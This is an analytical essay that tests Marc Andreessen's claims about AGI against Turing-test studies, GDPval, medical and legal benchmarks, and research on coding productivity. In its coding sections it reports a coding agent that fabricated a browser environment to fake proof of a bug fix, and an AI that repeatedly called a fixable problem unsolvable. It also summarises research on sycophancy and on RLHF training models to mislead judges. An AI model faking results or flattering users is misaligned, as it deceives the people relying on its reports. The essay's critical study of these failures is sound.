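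An older worry about the Turing test is that people are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of ELIZA, a program that looks for key words and sends back stock replies. It might respond to a sentence containing "father" with a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block concludes that a more complex but no more intelligent program might fool almost anybody.

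The experiments only partly support this. Most interrogators were not fooled by ELIZA, and several of those who chose it over a real person explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which is more a mistake about modern chatbots than a sign of gullibility. The persona prompt looks more like a trick, since it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more capable. But slang alone would hardly be enough to beat a real person in a direct comparison, because the model also has to follow the conversation and reply plausibly to whatever comes up.

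Turing argued that an interrogator could test a machine's understanding by asking follow-up questions. He compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet why the first line compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The witness answers that "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "winter", which would scan, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

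This is a good defence of the test as it could be run. An interrogator can ask for a computer program, or teach the witness an invented game and then play it. We would learn a great deal from several hours of such questioning by determined experts, and it would come close to the second stage of Legg's test for AGI. But in the five-minute studies, the typical conversation was eight messages long and mostly chat, so the passes so far are weak evidence of general ability.

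Block's main argument is that even a perfect score, on a test of any fixed length, would not prove intelligence. Suppose programmers wrote down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, and stored them all in a machine. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that began exactly as the current one has and sends the next line. It could pass any hour-long test, including Turing's sonnet exam, but it would only be playing back lines its programmers had thought of. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, calls the argument unsound and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

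Nobody could build a machine that looks up all its answers. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) plausible messages of that length, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real chatbot that copes with hours of new questions must therefore be working out at least some of its answers. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

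Block's argument counts more against Turing than against Andreessen. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, whereas Andreessen is talking about how good the answers are. If the stored replies were better than a doctor's, a patient would have little reason to care where they came from.

### Whether AGI could arrive unnoticed

ChatGPT is a poor example of a milestone that people overlooked, because many people said in 2023 that it had passed the Turing test, before anyone had demonstrated this. The commentary that Jones and Bergen cite from that year includes an article in *Nature* headlined "ChatGPT broke the Turing test" and a TechRadar opinion piece that made much the same claim.

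GPT-4.5's actual pass fits Andreessen's story better. By 2025 many researchers no longer saw the test as a good measure of intelligence, and *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* suggested in response to the result that the test's historical role was ending. A machine can evidently reach a famous milestone after most people have stopped caring about it. Something similar could happen with AGI, especially since researchers disagree about what it is and abilities arrive unevenly, so there may never be one obvious day to announce it. Turing also expected a gradual change, predicting that by the end of the twentieth century people would talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted."

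None of this is a reason to think that AGI has arrived, because there would also be no headlines if it hadn't. The people who announced in 2023 that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test were relying on their impressions of it, and controlled tests of GPT-3.5 that year didn't support their conclusion. Andreessen's claim about experts also needs controlled testing.

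## Whether AI answers beat expert answers 99% of the time

Andreessen's remark about experts could mean that he prefers the AI's answers, that they are better, or that they are better in every field he asks about. There is little reason to doubt his preference, but his argument for AGI depends on the answers being better than the right specialist's in nearly every field. No published test with human judges comes close to 99%. The best result for a model he named is about 85%, from a test run by the model's developer.

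### Why preferring an answer doesn't make it better

Someone who asks a cardiologist and a chatbot the same question can judge which reply is clearer, fuller and more polite, but usually can't judge whether the recommended dose is right. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people read medical answers from doctors and from an AI. The participants could not reliably tell the two apart. They found the AI's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

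Knowing which answer came from the AI could bias Andreessen. Some people distrust chatbots' answers, but an investor in AI companies is more likely to favor them. A blind comparison, which hides the source of each answer, would remove this bias.

Andreessen also chooses the questions. People soon learn what a chatbot is bad at and stop asking it about those things, which raises the share of good answers without any change in the model. So even if 99% accurately described his own experience, it would apply only to the questions he asks an AI, which may be quite different from the questions people ask experts.

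Flattery also makes it harder to judge a chatbot's answers. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so the models learn to give answers that raters like. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that chatbots often shifted their answers towards the user's stated opinion, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that such training made a model better at convincing judges who had only a few minutes per answer, but no better at the tasks. These experiments used older models, and companies have worked on the problem since. But a user who thinks a chatbot is brilliant because it agrees with him would find it hard to notice his mistake.

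### How many comparisons it would take

A proper test of the 99% figure would need hundreds of comparisons. If the AI loses to the expert 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through *n* independent comparisons without a loss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 299. So a tester who sees no losses in 300 blind comparisons can say with 95% confidence that the true loss rate is below 1%. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

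If the AI loses once, the number of comparisons needed rises to about 473. An AI that comfortably met the standard, losing only 0.5% of the time, would have just a 22% chance of getting through 299 comparisons without a loss, so a fair test would probably need to be larger. These numbers are for a single overall rate. Showing that the AI meets the standard in each of ten fields, including medicine and law, would take about 3,000 comparisons.

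Andreessen was speaking loosely on a podcast, so his 99% figure shouldn't be read as a precise estimate. If he meant "nearly always", a smaller test would be enough, but it would still need blind comparisons between AI answers and those of suitable experts, judged by people who know the subject.

### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is the closest anyone has come to such a test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses and audio technicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task comes with some files and requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides.

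The researchers compared models with people on 220 of these tasks. Epoch AI explains that a grader from the same occupation sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and ranks them. Grading one comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, far more than the rule of three requires.

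In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The following April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. This is fast progress, but GPT-5.5 still lost about 15% of the time, 15 times as often as Andreessen's figure allows. Since 84.9% includes ties, its share of outright wins must be somewhat lower. The Claude and Gemini models listed are newer than the ones Andreessen named, so his versions probably did no better.

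The score is harder to interpret because two professionals judging the same pair of deliverables agreed only 71% of the time. If, leaving ties aside, every comparison has a right verdict and each grader independently reaches it with the same probability *p*, then two graders agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and 71% agreement implies that *p* is about 82%. Under these assumptions, an AI that was slightly better than the professional on every task would be recorded as winning only about 82% of the time. So a score of 85% doesn't rule out that GPT-5.5 was usually a little better, even on many of the tasks it lost. But it is strong evidence against the AI being *clearly* better 99% of the time, because graders would then agree far more often and the score would be close to 99%.

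The same disagreement counts against Andreessen's claim. Professionals who spend an hour on each comparison often disagree about which work is better, so a single judge who prefers the AI's answer 99% of the time is probably responding to something other than quality as the professionals see it.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked a new set of graders how serious GPT-5's losses were. The graders thought the model's work was better in about 23% of these cases, and most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Win rates don't measure how serious the losses are, so an adviser who is slightly better 99 times out of 100 and disastrously wrong once may well be the worse adviser.

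Several features of the test make it an imperfect guide to questions like Andreessen's:

- The tasks come with all the necessary context. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out what was missing.
- Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours. This is good for Andreessen's case, since most questions people ask an expert are much shorter than that.
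- Models did poorly on plain text, the form that most chatbot answers take. GPT-5 did best on it in 2025, but Patwardhan and colleagues still describe the win rates as low. The plain-text tasks came from a different mix of occupations, so the format may not be the cause.
- The grading wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

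### When AI does the judging

OpenAI's latest published GDPval figures are still those from April. The tables in its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead give scores on GDPval-AA, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, give scores on neither version.

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks, but AI models do the judging, and they mostly compare one model's work with another's. Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the version introduced in June 2026 put the work of human experts at about 1,000 points. The last column below shows how often each model should therefore beat a professional, calculated with the standard Elo formula from the ratings OpenAI published in July.

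| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | GDPval-AA v2 rating | Implied win rate against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 962 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1,494 | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1,748 | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 1,760 | 98.8% |

This is the best numerical support for Andreessen's 99%, although it comes from models released after he spoke. But the implied rates are nine points higher than the verdicts in OpenAI's own test for GPT-5.5 and 22 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties can't explain differences in both directions. The models also worked with different tools in the two tests. An AI judge may be biased, and a small bias grows when a chain of comparisons between models is used to estimate how they compare with people. OpenAI's automated grader for the original test agreed with human experts 66% of the time, which is close to the 71% for two humans but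 leaves plenty of room for systematic error.

Later scores don't settle whether AI answers beat expert answers 99% of the time. The November leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are tied. This version sets its scale by fixing a DeepSeek model at 1,600 points, not by human performance, so Claude's score doesn't show that it beats professionals by 866 points.

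Newer models don't always do better, either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the June version, possibly because Astra took only about half as many steps on each task. A model can also beat a professional and still make mistakes. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, Astra met every requirement on 31% of its attempts. There is no human score for comparison, and a busy professional might well miss a requirement too.

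### Medicine

Andreessen called chatbots the best doctor in history, so medicine is a natural field to check. The evidence for AI's medical knowledge is strong. OpenAI's HealthBench test consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and doctors wrote the marking scheme for each one. An answer gains points for things like telling the user to call an ambulance and loses them for errors. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, also reports what happened when doctors tried to improve the models' answers. They could improve on answers from the September 2024 models, but not on answers from the April 2025 models.

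By 2026 companies were reporting scores on a harder version, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and GPT-6 Astra 63.4%. OpenAI (2026) later corrected the HealthBench figures in the main text of Astra's safety documentation, so the last score needs some caution. A score of 63.4% means the model earned that share of the available points after an adjustment for length, not that 37% of its advice was wrong. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.4 to mark the answers in its own runs of the test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

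These tests measure what the model writes, but a patient also has to describe the problem and act on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested that whole process in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some participants used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

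The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right condition when a model suggested several.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so its models are out of date. Newer ones ask better questions and might well close much of the gap. But the trial shows why a model's score alone isn't enough to judge how much its users benefit. Andreessen may also be better than most people at questioning a chatbot, in which case his experience would be a poor guide to theirs.

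*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer product, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI had launched that January. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 variations, and compared its advice on urgency with the doctors'. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated 52% of all the emergencies. In some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised getting checked within a day or two when the patient needed to go to hospital at once. It was also more likely to change its advice in borderline cases if the description mentioned that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor.

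The 52% may overstate how often the product would fail in use, because written cases leave out the follow-up questions of a real conversation and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. Even so, that figure is hard to reconcile with an AI doctor that gives the better answer 99% of the time. The product predates GPT-5.5, and nobody has published a comparable trial of December's models with real patients.

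### Law

The best comparison in law is the *Vals Legal AI Report*, an October 2025 study of legal research by the testing company Vals AI. Lawyers and four AI products answered the same 200 questions about American law. The lawyers could use their normal research tools but no generative AI. They scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product, did about as well as the three built for lawyers.

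AI already outscored lawyers on average months before the models Andreessen named came out, which supports the claim that AI answers are often better. But a lead of five to nine points on an average score is far from winning on 99 questions out of 100, and the lawyers did better on some types of questions, especially complicated ones involving several jurisdictions.

Averages can also mislead in legal research, where a court can punish a lawyer for a well-argued brief that cites a nonexistent judgment. Harvey LAB-AA, a newer test of legal work, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis, three AI judges mark each document against a list of criteria. The test has 120 tasks and no human baseline, so it can rank models but can't show whether any of them beats a lawyer.

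### When the model doesn't know

A good expert sometimes says "I don't know". AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests whether models do the same. It has 3,000 factual questions that models must answer without looking anything up. The firm reports a model's accuracy separately from its "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all the questions it didn't get right. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, although only 24% of its replies were false.

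A more knowledgeable model can therefore have a higher rate of guessing when it doesn't know the answer and still give fewer wrong answers overall. If it knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 60% of the rest, it gives six wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that knows half the answers and guesses on 20% of the rest gives ten wrong answers.

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a rate of 59% (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In late October, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). So a low rate is possible, but two of the strongest models guess at least half the time.

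Chatbots can usually search the web, and they make fewer factual errors when they do. The rates also don't directly measure the models available in May. But they do show that a confident tone is a poor sign of knowledge in some of today's best models. To a user like Andreessen, who can't check most answers himself, a fluent guess looks just like a correct answer, and will often look better than an expert's admission that the evidence is unclear.

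### The advice people actually get

Andreessen told Rogan about having food poisoning and using a chatbot to get through it. Being able to ask the same question five times at three in the morning had medical value, because it makes a patient more likely to keep drinking fluids and less likely to panic.

But his recovery is almost no evidence of whether the advice was accurate, because most healthy adults get over food poisoning within a few days whatever anyone tells them. The hard part is spotting the rare case that looks like food poisoning but is something like appendicitis. ChatGPT Health did badly on this type of judgement, and one patient who had the common illness can't test it.

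The best defence of Andreessen's claim is that all of these tests compare AI with an idealised expert. Real experts make mistakes and disagree with each other, as the GDPval graders did in 29% of their comparisons. They are also slow and expensive. The professionals in GDPval needed nearly seven hours per task on average, at an estimated cost of $361. Most people with a medical or legal question at night have no expert to call, and must choose between a chatbot, a search engine and waiting until morning.

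This seems right, and for most people it is a better question than the one Andreessen answered. But AI doesn't automatically win that comparison. The control group in the Oxford trial had those everyday alternatives and did at least as well as the people with chatbots. Checking the AI's work also takes up much of the time it saves. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, but once Patwardhan and colleagues allowed for an expert to review its work and redo whatever fell short, the overall gain in speed was only 12%. A model that wins more often would save more time, since less of its work would need redoing.

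The reply also changes the claim, because Andreessen's argument is about the experts he can reach, not the advice most people can get. An AI that beats the advice most people can get may be very useful without being better than the experts.

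## Whether AI now codes better than the best programmers

Andreessen supported his claim about programmers partly by telling Rogan that two famous ones, Linus Torvalds and John Carmack, had declared over the holidays at the end of 2025 that AI was better at coding than they were. Torvalds doesn't say this in his known remarks about AI, and no such statement by Carmack is known. Many other good programmers did report a sharp change that winter, and most of them had stopped writing code by hand. But they were saying that AI had become good enough to write the code, which is a weaker claim than Andreessen's. He also claimed that programmers now produce 20 times more per hour, which is far above anything researchers have measured.

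### What Torvalds and Carmack said

Torvalds created Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes to their code. Carmack wrote much of the code for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, and announced in 2019 that he would work on AGI. If both men had said that AI now codes better than they do, that would be good evidence for Andreessen's claim.

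Andreessen told an earlier version of the story on *Lenny's Podcast* in January 2026, saying that the world's best programmers, "including Linus Torvalds", had "basically said" over the break that AI was now coding better than they could. He didn't mention Carmack. The word "basically" suggests that he was paraphrasing.

He may have been thinking of a note that Torvalds attached to a hobby project about guitar pedals, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 11 January. Torvalds said he had made one part of the project, a Python tool that displays sound samples, by "vibe-coding", which means describing a program and letting an AI write it. He said he knew very little Python and would normally have copied examples from the web, so he "cut out the middle-man -- me". According to press reports, he wrote the project's C code himself, and C is the main language of Linux.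 So the note shows that AI was more useful than Torvalds in a language he hardly knows, and many human programmers probably would be too.

Torvalds was more enthusiastic in later remarks, which Willison also collected. In July 2026 he told a Linux mailing list that AI was "clearly" useful, though this might have been less clear a year earlier. He added that anyone who objected to AI in Linux could start their own version or walk away.

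In August Torvalds described "a debug session from hell" on a graphics driver, in which AI had done much of the "grunt-work". The AI told him several times that the problem was unsolvable and that they should write a report about it. He kept pushing, the AI kept adding and analysing debugging code, and the session ended with a fix. He then let the AI write the message describing the change. This is only one case, but it came three months after the Rogan episode, and without Torvalds the AI would have stopped before finding a fix.

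The Carmack statement closest to Andreessen's version is a post from April 2025, eight months before the holidays. Techdirt's *John Carmack* reports that he was answering worries that AI would trivialise the skills of programmers and artists. He compared AI to earlier "power tools" that had made his own first programming skills obsolete. In the passage that Willison quotes, he expected AI to help the best developers "reach even greater heights", and he expected dedicated teams to keep making better games than anyone could get from a prompt. He describes AI there as a tool for the best programmers and doesn't say that it is better than they are. Carmack often posts on X, where a passing remark is easy to miss, so he may have said something closer to Andreessen's version.

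### The change other programmers reported

Andreessen could have quoted several people who came closer to his point. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison reprinted. He added "a number of asterisks", but said the new models could get through large, long tasks. By March, he said, he had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*).

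Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis and blogs as antirez, gave the most detailed account. In January he listed four jobs that he had done with AI in hours instead of weeks:

- He updated a library for editing text on the command line and built a testing framework for it.
- He fixed intermittent failures in Redis's own tests, which depended on awkward details of timing.
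- He got a 700-line C library for running a small language model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote it in five minutes, and it ran about 15% slower than the standard software.
- He gave Claude Code the design document for changes he had already made to Redis, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes.

Sanfilippo is a good witness because he doesn't seem to want this to be true. In the same post, he said he loved writing software line by line and didn't want AI to succeed economically. He still concluded that writing the code yourself no longer made sense for most projects, except for fun. But he said success depended on the kind of programming and on giving the model good hints. In the fourth job, for instance, an expert had already worked out the design.

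Companies made similar statements. *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, as saying that the company's best developers "have not written a single line of code since December". Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had also stopped writing code by hand and had not resumed by June, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both men had reasons to sound impressive, since Söderström was speaking on an earnings call and Cherny's employer sells the tool.

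Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of each other at the end of 2025, according to LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026). The Christmas break probably mattered because, as Fowler (2026) points out in *November Inflection*, it gave people who had been too busy with their jobs time to try the models. That winter is also a possible alternative to Andreessen's own date for AGI. But the change came earlier for Ronacher (2025), who created the Python web framework Flask. He had been working "almost entirely hands-off" since about June 2025, and compared his role to leading "a virtual programmer intern".

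Excellent programmers have stopped typing code, which shows that AI is very useful to them but not that it codes better than they do. People delegate work to a less skilled helper when the helper is good enough and much faster or cheaper, as a senior lawyer does when a junior drafts a contract. The programmers still choose what to build, give the AI hints and judge the results.

Some programmers weren't persuaded. Markus Persson, who created *Minecraft*, called people who advocate writing code with AI "incompetent or evil" (Fore, 2026, *Billionaire founder of Minecraft slams anyone advocating using AI to write code*). That is more an insult than an argument, but it shows that famous programmers were divided.

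In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu, a heavy user of coding agents, describes asking OpenAI's agent in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for proof and got a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Luu says any firm would fire a person for this, but he went on to use agents more because they were so useful. The model is now old, but the story shows how AI can be extremely productive and still need a skilled person to notice when something is wrong.

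Programming contests are the fairest direct comparison with the best people, and their results support Andreessen. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team. But contest problems are short, exactly stated and easy to check, so they don't test much of a programmer's skill, which is changing a large system without breaking it and deciding what it should do.

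### Testing the figure of 20

Andreessen's productivity figure had risen since January, when he said on *Lenny's Podcast* that friends who were very good coders felt they had become 10 times as good. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer quoted by Nolan, also claimed a tenfold gain and warned that it was exhausting people.

A factor of 20 is believable for some tasks. If Sanfilippo did two 40-hour weeks of work in four hours, he worked 20 times faster. But he picked jobs that suited AI, and a programmer's week also includes meetings, reading other people's code and working out what users want. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. When writing code is half the work, even doing it instantly only doubles the output. To reach 20, AI would have to speed up at least 95% of the work. Agents also test and debug, so *f* is larger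 than it used to be, but 95% is a very large share of a programmer's job.

Someone who runs 20 bots and checks on each of them every ten minutes, as Andreessen described, has 30 seconds for each check. That is enough to answer a simple question, but not to review a difficult change.

The best-known experiment on the subject is a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed on some tasks and forbidden on the others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. But the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust all estimates based on how productive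 people feel, including those of Andreessen's friends.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the tasks that would have benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This reluctance is evidence that AI had become valuable to them, but it doesn't show how valuable.

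Two newer studies use records of actual work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, meaning proposed changes to shared code that are normally reviewed before they go in, doubled. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by submitting obviously broken code. They may have met it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as people tend to do when managers measure output by the number of pieces.

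Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

The table converts all of these results into multiples of what programmers did without AI.

| Source | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
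| Andreessen, May 2026 | Output per hour, by his estimate | 20 |
| Andreessen's friends, January 2026 | How good they felt they had become | 10 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Coding activity | up to 2.8 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | 2 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software releases | 1.3 |
| METR, from August 2025 | Speed on tasks, developers from the first trial | 1.2 |
| METR, early 2025 | Speed on tasks | 0.84 |

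Andreessen's figure is seven times the highest measured one and about 15 times the figure for releases. The measured figures are averages over many developers, some of whom surely gain much more. Tools have also improved since the researchers gathered their data. Neither point can explain a gap that large.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

If coding activity rose 2.8 times and releases 1.3 times, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. Some of the added activity may be useful, such as extra testing, but some is probably waste, because agents make many attempts and often write more code than the job needs.

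Reviewing takes up much of the time that AI saves on writing code. Shah and Oram (2026), in *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?*, report that maintainers, who look after software projects and decide which changes go in, are complaining about the burden of AI-written contributions. This is hardest on open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing and anyone can submit a change. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that AI has made code easy to create, but someone at a company still has to understand it to take responsibility for it. He allows a few exceptions, including prototypes and software that people make only for themselves.

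Better testing could remove some of this burden. Luu has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no human review produce better software than any workflow that relies on review. But he also finds that software in general seems worse than ever, even though AI has made testing easier. Most teams evidently aren't using it to test more.

Users have limited time for new software. Programmers also tended to write the most valuable programs first, when writing code took more work, so what AI adds is often worth less. Sanfilippo had long wanted his testing framework but couldn't justify the work for a side project. He was glad to have it, but few other people will notice it.

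Download figures don't count a tool that someone builds for one office, or a repair that makes an existing program more reliable. The benefit to users could therefore be larger than those figures suggest, though nobody has shown that it approaches a factor of 20.

These studies are much stronger evidence against the figure of 20 than against the claim that AI codes better than the best programmers, because even a perfect coder would have to wait for reviewers, managers and customers.

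### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests on a model's code. Code can pass them and still be too clumsy or hard to read for any careful maintainer to want it. FrontierCode 2.0, which the AI coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the shared code.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. One of the strongest public models therefore still falls short of this standard about half the time, six months after Andreessen said that AI had overtaken the best programmers. The models he named are several versions older and would presumably do worse.

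The best programmers wouldn't necessarily succeed where AI failed. Maintainers reject plenty of human changes too, and top programmers might also score well below 100% on the same tasks. Testing Andreessen's claim properly would require a blind comparison in which maintainers judge changes by both AI and top programmers. The 49.1% result does show that a person still needs to review the code before merging it.

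### From coding to "everything else"

Andreessen told Rogan that after coding, "everything else is coming right behind". In January he had more carefully predicted that AI would get really good at reasoning "in any domain in which there are verifiable answers". The difference matters because programming is unusually easy to check.

When companies train a model to code, the model attempts a programming task many times, a computer runs tests on each attempt, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kind of code that passed. Nobody has to read the code. Even a model that nearly always fails can learn this way. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Torvalds wrote in 2001 that nobody could design anything better than the product of "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error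 with a feedback cycle", which fairly describes this kind of training. Tests also help an agent while it works, because it can run its code, read the error message and try again.

Mathematics has the same advantage when a proof is in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, and AI progress in mathematics has closely followed progress in programming. Games such as chess and the parts of engineering that have accurate simulators also have this advantage. Physics, chemistry and biology, which Andreessen also lists, have it only partly. A computer can check a calculation in seconds, but finding out whether a drug works takes years of trials.

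Most professional work is harder to check automatically than code. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but not that the argument will persuade a judge. A business strategy may take five years to succeed or fail, and luck will affect the result. As Nolan reports, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune made this objection in February, arguing that automated testing made coding easier to automate than other knowledge work.

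Andreessen could reasonably reply that training doesn't require a perfect check. Experts can write marking schemes, as doctors did for HealthBench, and an AI can use them to grade thousands of answers. The best published score on GDPval also rose quickly, though most of the occupations it covers have no equivalent of a programmer's tests. So AI can still improve quickly in fields without automatic checks, possibly because skills learned in coding and mathematics carry over.

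But imperfect checks reward whatever satisfies the checker, just as human ratings can reward flattery. Similarly, when Luu asked his agent for proof, it made a convincing fake. He caught it because he could run the software himself. A client who gets a persuasive but mistaken legal opinion may not discover the mistake until the case reaches court.

Programming also involves judgments that no test can check, such as whether a feature is worth building or whether the next person will understand the code. AI has improved more slowly at these judgments than at writing code that runs. They are the parts of programming most like law or management, so "right behind" is probably too optimistic for those fields.

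## Whether AI can do whole jobs, and what follows for employment

A bookkeeper at a small firm spends little of her week answering questions about accounting. She plans backwards from the tax return deadline, remembers which customers pay late and chases missing invoices. If she enters a payment twice in March, she has to catch the mistake before it carries into April's figures, and she has to answer for any errors in the return. An AI could answer every accounting question better than she does and, like the forgetful consultant, still be unable to do her job.

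The models Andreessen named in May 2026 could do many tasks that take a skilled person hours, but probably few whole jobs. December's models can do a good deal more, but people still assign their work, check it and do part of it. Andreessen also claims that mass unemployment from AI is a "red herring", which is easier to believe if AI still needs people to work with it than if it is as smart as they are.

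Recovering from errors is especially important in long projects. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left would rise to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). So an AI can get much better at long projects by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often.

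Responsibility is harder to automate. A client can't sue a model and an employer can't discipline one, so a person normally has to check the work and answer for it.

### How METR measures long tasks

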